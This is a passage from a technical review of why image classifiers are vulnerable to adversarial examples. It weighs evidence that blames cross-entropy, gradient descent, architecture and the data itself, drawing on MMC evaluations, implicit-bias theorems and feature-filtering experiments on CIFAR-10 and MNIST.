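Croce and Hein confirmed the result on a ResNet-110 that Pang and colleagues had released. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from the reported 31.4% to 0.00%. They also ran ordinary PGD with different attack objectives, which helps show why the original evaluation failed.

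| Test of MMC | What the attacker tried to do | Network | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Pang and colleagues, PGD, 50 steps | Increase the distance from the correct centre | ResNet-32 | 24.8 |
| Pang and colleagues, PGD, 50 steps | Increase the distance from the correct centre | ResNet-110 | 31.4 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Reach each wrong centre in turn | Not stated | under 0.5 |
| Croce and Hein, PGD, 100 steps | Raise the cross-entropy | ResNet-110 | about 86 |
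| Croce and Hein, PGD, 100 steps | Raise the best wrong logit above the correct one | ResNet-110 | 0.5–1.9 |

### Why the two evaluations disagree

Tramèr and colleagues write that the MMC paper contains no analysis of adaptive attacks and that its evaluation relies on attacks that maximise cross-entropy. This is incorrect, because the final version describes the attacks on the MMC loss and labels them adaptive. The released code may have caused the misunderstanding. According to its instructions, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, the attacks use softmax cross-entropy unless the user edits a function in the attack library.

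Pang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, but the attacks were weak. Moving the features away from the correct centre is a poor way to get a wrong answer, because most directions away from it don't lead to another centre. For example, features three times as far from the origin as their own centre, in the same direction, are 20 away from it but 32.7 from every other centre, so the network still gives the correct answer. The midpoint between two centres, where the answer changes, is only about 7.5 away from each. An attacker who maximises the distance from the correct centre would therefore choose the farther point, even though the attack fails there. The attack also starts in an almost arbitrary direction, since for features close to their centre the gradient points along the small error left after training.

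Their appendix describes a better objective, which moves the features both towards the nearest wrong centre and away from the correct one. They call it the optimal choice for causing a misclassification, but they used it only in the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful $\ell_2$ perturbation. In PGD and SPSA they used the weaker objectives. Croce and Hein used the logit difference, which is twice the better objective when the logits are negative squared distances. With it, plain PGD broke the network almost completely.

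This also explains why SPSA didn't reveal the problem. A gradient-free attack can expose misleading gradients, but here SPSA optimized the same poor objective as PGD, so their agreement was little evidence of robustness.

The targeted attacks were weak in a different way, because Pang and colleagues seem to have tried only one target per image, while Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes. The attacks used the same objective as Tramèr and colleagues did, apart from a factor of one half, and left ResNet-32 with 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. If nine attempts each failed on 26.6% of images independently, all nine would fail on fewer than one image in 100,000. Attempts on the same image are not independent, but the extra targets alone could still account for much of the gap. Tramèr and colleagues don't give the number or size of their steps for this attack, so differences in those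 may have contributed too.

One of the original results already looked suspicious. The Carlini–Wagner attack, with the better objective, fooled the MMC network with perturbations whose average $\ell_2$ length was only 0.17. Changing all 3,072 colour values by the full 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74. The smaller perturbations could have exceeded the 8/255 limit on a few pixels, but they strongly suggested that many successful perturbations existed within it.

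### What is left of the argument

MMC did arrange the features as intended. A largest logit near 0 means that an image's features lie very close to a class centre, and the logits around −200 fit the planned distances between centres. Tramèr and colleagues thus incidentally confirmed the feature-space part of the theory. But the same network lost nearly all its accuracy at 8/255, so dense, well-separated features are not enough for robustness. MMC is also a counterexample to the strongest claim against cross-entropy, because these networks were vulnerable despite being trained without cross-entropy or a softmax.

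MMC may still have a smaller, real benefit. In the same Carlini–Wagner tests, fooling the cross-entropy network took an average perturbation of 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the MMC network. If the attack was equally effective against both, MMC roughly doubled the distance to the boundary, which would still be far too little to matter at 8/255. Fooling the adversarially trained cross-entropy networks took 0.63 or more. With random noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to the pixels, accuracy was 69.3% with MMC and 52.0% with cross-entropy. Gradient masking cannot explain that difference, because random noise doesn't use gradients. However, resisting random noise is much easier than resisting an attacker.

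The gains with adversarial training are harder to judge. According to Pang and colleagues, switching from cross-entropy to MMC added 5.7 points of robust accuracy with targeted adversarial training and 1.1 points with untargeted. But when Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained MMC network, they found 43.5% robust accuracy where Pang and colleagues had reported 55.0%, a correction of 11.5 points that is larger than either gain.

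The network's loss also still distorted the attack. PGD on cross-entropy left it with 56% accuracy, and PGD on the logit difference left it with 44%. For a network that Madry and colleagues had trained adversarially with cross-entropy, the two figures differed by only about a point. The original comparison therefore probably favoured MMC. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of several ordinary adversarially trained networks by three to five points. A similar correction would leave Pang and colleagues' cross-entropy network at around 50%, ahead of MMC. This is a rough guess, because the networks and the original attacks differed, and Croce and Hein did not test the matching cross-entropy ResNet-32.

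## The argument that architecture and gradient descent matter more than the loss

Pang and colleagues' networks were vulnerable even when trained without cross-entropy, so cross-entropy cannot be the only cause. Several groups have looked for other causes in gradient descent and the architecture. They construct a robust network for artificial data, then prove that training produces a fragile one instead.

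Most of the theorems are about two classes and networks with two layers:

$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j\,[w_j^\top x + b_j]_+ .$$

Each term is one neuron, which is active on an input when the bracket is positive and otherwise contributes nothing. The sign of $N(x)$ gives the predicted class. Neurons with $v_j > 0$ are called positive neurons because they push $N(x)$ toward the positive class when active, and the rest are called negative neurons.

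### A margin measured in parameters

With logistic loss, gradient descent leads a linear classifier towards the widest margin between inputs, as Soudry and colleagues proved. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved a weaker counterpart for networks. Write $\theta$ for all the parameters joined into one vector. Its length grows without limit, but its direction approaches a stationary point of

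$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n N(x_n) \ge 1 \text{ for all } n.$$

The theorem assumes logistic or exponential loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that its output scales with a fixed power of its parameters. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that this allows convolutional layers but not residual connections or biases after the first layer, so it excludes ResNets. Similar results hold for gradient descent with ordinary steps and for cross-entropy with many classes.

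A stationary point here is one that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equivalent of a zero gradient for constrained problems. Every solution of the problem satisfies them, but a KKT point may not even be a local optimum.

The bigger difference from the linear case is that minimising the weights doesn't necessarily keep the boundary far from the data. In a linear classifier, the shortest weight vector that meets the constraints gives the widest margin. In a network, $\|\theta\|^2$ sums the squared weights of every neuron, but the distance from an input to the boundary depends on which neurons are active nearby and how their effects combine, so the network with the smallest parameters can have a boundary very close to the data.

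### Three networks that fit the same data

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates this with examples at right angles to one another. With 100 examples in 100 dimensions, for instance, example $i$ has the value 10 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The first 50 are positive and the rest negative, and any two are 14.1 apart. All three networks in the table output exactly +1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one, so they have the same training loss.

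| Network | Output of a neuron | Smallest $\theta^\top\theta$ | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One neuron per example, with a threshold | $[x_j/5 - 1]_+$ | 204 | 5 |
| One neuron per example, no threshold | $[x_j/10]_+$ | 20 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per class | $[\text{sum of the class's 50 coordinates}/10]_+$ | 2.8 | 1.0 |

(Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight changes nothing, so the third column uses the cheapest split between the layers.)

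In the first network, a neuron turns on only when its coordinate exceeds 5, so a perturbation shorter than 5 leaves the correct neuron on and all the others off. In the second, all the other neurons are exactly at their switching points, so an attacker can raise all 50 coordinates of the opposite class slightly and the effects add up. Raising each by 0.2 is enough to cancel the correct neuron, and the total change has a length of only 1.4. In the third, the attacker can also lower the 50 coordinates of the correct class, so changing each coordinate by just 0.1 is enough.

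Vardi and colleagues compare the first two networks. The third is the smallest network without biases that fits these examples, and it is the most fragile of the three. The best linear boundary is also exactly 1.0 from every example, so this network's nonlinearity doesn't put its boundary any farther from them.

### Why training does not reach the robust network

For a two-layer network, the KKT conditions include

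$$w_j = v_j\sum_n \lambda_n y_n s_{nj}\, x_n, \qquad b_j = v_j\sum_n \lambda_n y_n s_{nj}.$$

The multipliers $\lambda_n$ are never negative, and $s_{nj}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active on example $n$ and 0 if it is not. At the switching point, $s_{nj}$ can take any value between 0 and 1. The bias is the same sum as the weights, with each example replaced by 1.

This rules out the robust network, because its neurons have weights $0.02\,x_j$ and a bias of −1, and the conditions would require a bias of +0.02. Nar and colleagues' objection also came from gradient descent treating a bias as the weight on a constant input of 1.

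Vardi and colleagues prove that every KKT point is fragile on data like this. Suppose there are $m$ examples of length $\sqrt d$, and let $p$ be the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. The theorem requires

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

and a reasonable share of examples in each class. Then a perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ changes the network's answer on every training example, however wide the network is. If no inner product exceeds $cd$, for some $c$ below 1, there is also a network that fits the examples and withstands any perturbation up to $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$.

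With orthogonal examples, the theorem allows $m$ to be up to about a third of $d$. The table's dataset has three times as many examples as this limit allows. Within the limit, the successful perturbation stays below a fixed length as $d$ grows, while the distance between examples grows like $\sqrt d$. With random directions, the theorem covers only about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, and the perturbation grows roughly like $d^{1/4}$.

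The proof uses one direction for every attack, the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones:

$$u = \sum_n y_n x_n .$$

The first KKT equation implies that a positive neuron's weights are a sum of terms $y_n x_n$ with non-negative coefficients. Each term has an inner product of at least $d - mp$ with $u$, because its inner product with itself is $d$ and the other examples can cancel only a little of that. So moving a positive example along $-u$ lowers the input to every positive neuron and, by the same argument, raises the input to every negative neuron.

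The negative neurons might be off at first, and turning them on could take a large perturbation if their biases were strongly negative. The second KKT equation prevents this by tying the biases to the weights. With orthogonal examples, a perturbation of length $\sqrt{m/d}$, or about 0.6 at most, brings every negative neuron to its switching point, and every step after that lowers the output. Together, the negative neurons have to bring the output down to −1 on the negative training examples, so they must respond strongly to $u$. A further perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ therefore reverses the classification.

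Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random points in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ from 100 to 1,000 and up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, far more than the theorem allows. A single perturbation along $u$, much shorter than $\sqrt d$, changed the answer on every example whose score was within 10% of the lowest. These examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the width from 100 neurons to 8,000 made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them, and the theorem covers only training examples.

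### Clusters and new examples

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limitations. The data come from $k$ clusters, each a Gaussian cloud around a centre of length $\sqrt d$, and the centres are nearly orthogonal. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the labels give the class but not the cluster. The training set needs only about $k\ln^2 d$ examples, but it can also be much larger than $d$.

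They prove that every KKT point classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but that a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the classification of nearly all of them. The data do allow a robust solution, since a two-layer network with one neuron per cluster and a suitable threshold withstands perturbations of size $\sqrt d/8$. If the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust at this scale.

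The attack is again a single direction, the positive centres minus the negative ones. It works on nearly every input, and on every network that training could converge to. Researchers see both effects in practice. Some perturbations fool a network on many images, and many perturbations transfer from one network to another.

To see why the number of clusters matters, take the linear classifier with weights

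$$w = \frac1d\sum_{q=1}^{k} y_q\mu_q ,$$

where $\mu_q$ is the centre of cluster $q$ and $y_q$ its label. It gives each example a score of about ±1, but the length of $w$ is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a perturbation of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to cancel the score. An example belongs to one cluster, yet the classifier responds to changes in the direction of all $k$. Frei and colleagues show that the trained ReLU network responds to all of them too.

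### Finer labels with the same loss

KKT points describe the limit of infinitely long training, which real training approaches very slowly. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses gradient descent over a finite number of steps from small random weights, with logistic loss, exactly orthogonal centres and a fixed second layer. Every positive neuron ends up pointing along the average of the positive centres, and every negative neuron along the average of the negative ones. The trained network therefore amounts to many copies of the one-neuron-per-class network from the table, and it fails at a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

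Li and colleagues then give each training example the label of its cluster and train a $k$-class network with softmax cross-entropy. Each neuron now learns a single cluster centre. To get a two-class prediction, they add the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. The resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

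The gradient of cross-entropy, $p_k - \mathbf 1[k=y]$, explains the difference. With two classes, every positive cluster that activates a positive neuron has about the same effect on its weights, so the neuron learns the clusters' average. With ten cluster labels and roughly equal starting probabilities, a cluster's own examples push its logit up with a gradient of about 0.9, and examples from each other cluster push it down with a gradient of about 0.1. The neurons that feed the logit therefore learn to distinguish their cluster from the rest.

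So cross-entropy with gradient descent can produce a robust network on the same data where it otherwise produces a fragile one. But the architecture changes along with the labels. In the $k$-class network, each group of neurons feeds only one logit, so the architecture already assigns neurons to clusters.

A low loss doesn't guarantee robustness, even with cluster labels. Li and colleagues construct a network in which the neuron for each cluster also responds to every other cluster of the same class. Its cross-entropy is practically zero, but it fails at the same small perturbation as the averaging network. A robust network can also reach a low loss, and gradient descent from small weights finds that one.

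They also tested the idea on real images. They trained one ResNet-18 to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, and another on the usual ten labels, then combined the second network's logits into a two-class answer. The network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit, and the same held when the two classes were odd and even MNIST digits. They used only standard PGD, so differences in logit scale could account for part of the gap. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on all ten labels, yet they fail on practically every image under attack at 8/255. If averaging explains that failure, the averaging must happen among hidden groups within each class, such as different breeds or poses of dog.

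### A different activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two-class labels and change the neurons. Their activation, pReLU, raises the ReLU's output to a power $p$ and divides by a power of the weights' length:

$$\frac{[w_j^\top x]_+^{\,p}}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}} .$$

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output times $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the weights. With $p = 3$ and an angle of 60°, the output is a quarter of the ReLU output.

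Early in training, this changes which clusters attract a neuron. Let $c_k$ be the cosine between a positive neuron and the centre of positive cluster $k$. The pull towards that centre is proportional to $c_k^{p-1}$, so the relative growth rate of $c_k$ is proportional to $c_k^{p-2}$. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with two centres. With an ordinary ReLU ($p = 1$), the smaller cosine has twice the relative growth rate, so the two even out. With $p = 3$, the larger one has twice the relative growth rate, so the neuron turns towards a single centre. With $p = 2$, their ratio stays the same.

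If the data are rescaled so that the centres have length 1, the averaging classifier for $K$ clusters fails at a perturbation of about $1/\sqrt K$. The one-centre-per-neuron classifier withstands perturbations up to almost $\sqrt2/2$ (about 0.71), half the distance between two centres. In 2024 Min and Vidal proved this for classifiers they built by hand, and only conjectured that training would produce them. Simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions supported the conjecture.

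*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) supplied the proof for pReLU. For $p > 2$ and tight clusters, gradient flow from small weights reaches a network that withstands perturbations of size nearly 0.71, and no classifier can do better. But the theorem uses the square loss, so it doesn't show that a new activation is enough to make *cross-entropy* training robust. It also requires each neuron to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others, a condition that random weights in high dimensions don't meet. In the paper's experiments, training from random weights reached the same result more slowly.

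Further experiments, with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, show that the remedy depends on details of the network and its initialization. Making the ReLU network four layers deep did not make it robust, and neither did replacing the ReLU with tanh, another common activation. The pReLU network became fragile when it started from large weights, and also when the division by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$ was removed. The last result is the most telling, because the network can represent the same functions without the division, since the outgoing weights can absorb the factor. Removing it changes only how gradient descent moves through those functions, so the resulting fragility can't come from what the architecture can express.

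Some evidence from real data suggests that pReLU also helps with cross-entropy. Min and Vidal trained small pReLU networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and robust accuracy under a strong version of PGD rose with $p$. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory cannot explain the gain. Min and Vidal suggest instead that the hidden features were more varied.

### What the square loss does

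The theorems on KKT points don't rule out cross-entropy as a cause of adversarial examples. They all assume a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, so they are as consistent with blaming that tail as with blaming gradient descent. Vardi notes that losses with other tails lead to different solutions, and that much less is known about nonlinear networks trained with the square loss.

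What is known suggests that the square loss would not help here. When the weights start small, the network's output stays close to zero while the neurons choose their directions, as Min and Vidal point out. During this phase, the loss matters only through its derivative at an output of zero:

| Loss for label $y$ and output $N$ | Derivative at $N = 0$ |
|---|---:|
| Exponential, $e^{-yN}$ | $-y$ |
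| Logistic, $\log(1+e^{-yN})$ | $-y/2$ |
| Square, $\tfrac12(y-N)^2$ | $-y$ |

The neurons therefore turn in the same directions under all three losses, only half as fast with the logistic loss.

In 2022, Boursier and colleagues studied the rest of training with the square loss, for ReLU networks and orthogonal examples. Min and Vidal cite their paper for the finding that the neurons align with the class averages. According to Vardi, Boursier and colleagues also proved that, from suitable starting weights, training converges to the smallest parameters that fit the labels exactly. On the 100-example dataset, and without biases, those parameters give the one-neuron-per-class network, which is the most fragile in the table.

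On data like this, the square loss can also produce the fragile averaging network, and cross-entropy with cluster labels can avoid it, so cross-entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fragility. This is good evidence against the strongest claim about cross-entropy, but it depends on small starting weights. If the weights start large, the neurons' directions may barely change before the network fits the data. Training with the square loss then stops because the loss is zero, whereas the exponential tail of cross-entropy keeps moving the network towards a KKT point. The choice of loss could matter in this case, which the early-phase argument doesn't cover.

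### From clusters to photographs

The theorems require far more dimensions than real images have. With ten orthogonal clusters and noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the assumptions of Frei and colleagues first hold at around 50 million dimensions, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues require $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$. These requirements are probably artifacts of the proofs, since the effect appears in Min and Vidal's simulations in 1,000 dimensions.

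The size of the effect is a more serious limit. With $K$ clusters, averaging reduces the perturbation a network can withstand from about 0.71 to $1/\sqrt K$, a factor of $\sqrt{K/2}$. That factor is only about 2.2 for ten clusters. CIFAR-10 images have at most 3,072 orthogonal directions, so even with a cluster in every direction it would be about 39. Averaging could make a network much more fragile than necessary only if the data contain many hidden clusters that training merges.

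It is unclear whether photographs have that structure. Min and Vidal found that, after subtracting the average image, two MNIST images of the same digit tend to be strongly correlated, while images of different digits have small or negative correlations. This is roughly what the theory assumes, but MNIST is much simpler than CIFAR-10. For photographs, Min and Vidal, like Li and colleagues, looked for clusters mainly in the features of pretrained networks. That leaves the same gap between margins in features and margins in images as in Nar and colleagues' argument.

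## The argument that the data makes networks vulnerable

Theorems about clusters describe what training does with given data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data itself. They argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training only for accuracy does nothing to discourage a network from using them.

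### Robust and non-robust features

Take two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$. A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

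A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the left inequality for some $\rho$ well above zero but fails the right one for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

For example, suppose that each of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph is on average 0.01 above some midpoint in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single value identifies the class only 54% of the time. Averaging all of them reduces the noise to 0.0018, so the average identifies the class almost every time. But an attacker who can change every value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can turn an average of +0.01 into −0.021. For this feature, $\rho$ is 0.98 and the worst-case average on the right is −2.1.

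### Training on filtered images

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to filter them out. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and recorded its penultimate-layer outputs for each training image. For each of these images, they then adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen training image over 1,000 steps so that it produced nearly the same outputs. They gave the result the label of the image whose outputs it matched. Only features that the adversarially trained network uses should still predict that label. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way using an ordinary network.

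They trained new networks on each dataset without attacks and tested them on unmodified photographs. The perturbation limits are $\ell_2$ lengths.

| Training | Accuracy, % | Robust accuracy at 0.25, % | Robust accuracy at 0.5, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
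| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

Changing the data while keeping the same loss raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%. So the fragility of networks trained with cross-entropy depends on the data. But the filter came from an adversarially trained network, so the new images also retain some of what that network learned from a different training objective.

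The gain also depends on the size of the attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cross-entropy and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. At 3/255, the network trained on filtered images had 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At the usual limit of 8/255, it had only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that most successful attacks at 8/255 exploited non-robust features still present in the filtered images. They argue that ordinary training on filtered images often cannot make a network rely on robust features, because a new network can process the same images differently from the one that filtered them.

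### Training on labels that look wrong

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the non-robust features. They perturbed each training image slightly, by an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, and then relabelled it as that class. The perturbed image of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but its label might be "frog".

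They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the label has almost no connection to what people see in the image. With shifted targets, each class gets the label of the next class on the list, so every dog is labeled "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs frogs and do very badly on the original test. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images with their true labels. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds.

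| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10, % | Restricted ImageNet, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, shifted targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with shifted targets gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for 16.2%. So it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible object, although both predicted its training labels. When Ilyas and colleagues generated the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the true class fell to 5.8% and the shifted class rose to 65.5%. Crawford and colleagues replicated the CIFAR-10 result, with accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for shifted ones.

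These numbers are hard to explain if adversarial perturbations are meaningless noise. Jacobsen and colleagues had to add the shortcut to shiftMNIST by hand, but these patterns also work on unaltered photographs.

### What other losses would reward

Someone who blames cross-entropy can accept both results and still argue that a brittle pattern does no harm until a loss rewards the network for using it. Cross-entropy rewards any feature that predicts the label, but this reward can fade before the network learns more robust features, an effect called gradient starvation.

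The first half of the reply is true of both cross-entropy and its alternatives. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is minus the average of the label times the score, where the score is a weighted sum of features. If the classes are equally common and the length of the weight vector is capped, the best weight for each feature is proportional to its usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, whether or not an attacker could reverse the feature.

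We can extend this to a whole family of losses in the setting that Ilyas and colleagues use for their theory. Images from two equally common classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. Train a linear classifier with weights $w$ and no bias on unlimited data, using any convex loss that depends only on the label times the score, $y\,w^\top x$. This includes the logistic loss, the square loss with targets ±1, and the hinge loss of support vector machines. The quantity $y\,w^\top x$ has

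$$\text{mean } w^\top\mu, \qquad \text{variance } w^\top \Sigma\, w.$$

For a given mean, more variance can only raise the average of a convex loss. The best weights therefore have the smallest variance for their mean, which gives

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

The choice of loss changes the length of $w$ but not its direction, so all these losses produce the same boundary and the same adversarial examples.

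Suppose one feature has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has class means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The best weights for these features are then in the ratio 1 to 250.

| Classifier | Accuracy, % | Robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.2, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best weights under any of these losses | almost 100 | almost 0 |
| Sturdy feature only | 84 | 79 |

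The example also bears on the other half of the reply, because the first classifier fails even though it uses the sturdy feature. The cause is the large weight it gives the brittle feature, and learning more sturdy features wouldn't help unless they displaced the brittle one. Fading reward may well explain why networks miss some meaningful features, but it doesn't explain why they use brittle ones. The simple loss above rewards every useful feature at a constant rate, however confident the classifier already is, and it still gives weight to the brittle ones.

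The choice of loss can matter when training data are limited and a classifier can separate them perfectly. Ilyas and colleagues sketch a two-feature problem in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but they overstate the case when they say that "any standard loss function" will learn a fragile one instead. The robust classifier ignores one of the two features, so its boundary is a straight line, and the widest-margin line must be at least as far from the nearest point as this one is. By Soudry and colleagues' theorem, gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually approaches the widest-margin line, apart from the complication with the bias. This may take impractically long, but the exponential tail of cross-entropy is an advantage here.

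None of this proves that deep networks would learn the same non-robust features under every loss. Repeating the relabelling experiment with the square loss would test this directly, but none of these groups reports having done so.

### Sigmoids in place of the softmax

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, did change the loss, as one of several controlled experiments. They suspected the softmax because its probabilities must add up to 1. When an attacker lowers the probability of the correct class, that of at least one wrong class has to rise. They replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that each probability could move independently. They also replaced ordinary cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy:

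$$L = -\log \sigma(z_y) - \sum_{k\neq y} \log\big(1-\sigma(z_k)\big).$$

Both networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. They trained on MNIST for 10 passes with Adam, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128 images. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss.

The accuracy curves crossed at a perturbation of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Below that size, the sigmoid network had a modest advantage because it lost accuracy more slowly than the softmax network. Above it, the sigmoid network did worse, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The sigmoid network was also less confident in its answers.

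This is weak evidence about losses that differ substantially from cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy is still a negative logarithm, and its gradient with respect to each logit, $\sigma(z_k) - \mathbf 1[k=y]$, has the same form as that of ordinary cross-entropy and also shrinks without ever reaching zero. Li, Fan and colleagues also deliberately chose a weak, single-step attack, since a strong one might have succeeded against every network and hidden the differences. But a single step can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so the curves may partly reflect how easy each network's gradient was to follow.

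The same problem affects their most favourable result. They replaced the final linear layer with one that measures how close an image's features are to a set of stored points, again trained with binary cross-entropy, and these networks stayed more accurate under the one-step attack. But Pang and colleagues' networks, which also classified by distance in feature space, looked robust until Tramèr and colleagues attacked them properly.

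The evidence for "geometric" causes comes from changing the task. In one experiment, they trained nine MNIST classifiers, on anything from two digits to all ten. Robustness fell as they added digits, even when they held the number of training images at 10,000. In another, they trained a ResNet-50 on three sets of images, each with 11 classes, 1,000 training images per class and 50 test images per class:

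| Dataset | What distinguishes the classes | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Styles | Photo-editing presets applied to the same photographs | Lowest |
| Content | Objects from ImageNet | Middle |
| Bands | Random pixels from separate brightness ranges, such as 0–23 and 24–47 | Highest |

The order matches the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. Robustness also fell when Li, Fan and colleagues made the brightness bands overlap. They conclude that geometric factors tend to be more direct causes of vulnerability, while statistical factors magnify the effect, especially by making networks confident in wrong answers.

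That is a reasonable reading of their results, but the three datasets differ in how much robustness is possible. If two editing styles change a photograph by only a few brightness steps, even a perfect classifier that tells them apart has a tiny margin. But people easily recognize ordinary photographs after perturbations that fool networks, so those classes must be far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. The distance between classes can't explain why training doesn't find one.

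### Attacks that don't use the data's features

Some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran showed in 2019 that an attacker can make images that fool one network but leave the predictions of similar networks unchanged. A network trained on such images with their target labels learns nothing useful about ordinary photographs. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, test accuracy was close to chance, at 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with shifted targets. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such examples exist and do not claim that non-robust features are the only cause of adversarial examples.

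Crawford and colleagues call these examples "adversarial bugs" and tried to measure how common they are. For each attacked network, they trained four more from different random starts. They measured how far a successful attack shifted the four networks' average prediction, relative to the typical difference between images of the two classes. A shift below 0.1 means the attack mostly exploited a quirk of one network. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a shift below 0.1.

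| Perturbation limit | Ordinary training, % | Sharpness-aware training, % | Adversarial training, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |

Bugs thus account for most successful attacks at the smallest limit and almost none at 8/255, at least in ordinary networks. This supports Ilyas and colleagues at the usual attack size. However, an attacker needs only one weakness to succeed, so the table shows which weakness PGD tends to exploit, but not which others were available.

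Sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but robust accuracy at 8/255 was still only 0.6%. The data was unchanged, so some of the vulnerability to the smallest attacks depends on how the optimiser searches.

A different objection is that non-robust features may be useful only for one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that contained only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier, then measured accuracy relative to training on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, supervised training with cross-entropy kept 64.5% of its accuracy. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same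 image, kept 7.4%, and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, kept 14.1%. With robust features instead, all three kept more than 77%.

The brittle patterns help mainly when a network learns from labels, but this doesn't show that the loss is to blame. Contrastive learning also uses a softmax cross-entropy, to predict which images belong together, so the task changed while the formula for the loss stayed nearly the same. Non-robust features extracted from the networks trained without labels didn't transfer to other kinds of training either, so each task may have brittle patterns of its own.

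Training without labels didn't produce robust networks. Even on filtered images meant to contain only robust features, contrastive learning gave a robust accuracy of 0.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, gave 2.73%.

### Superposition

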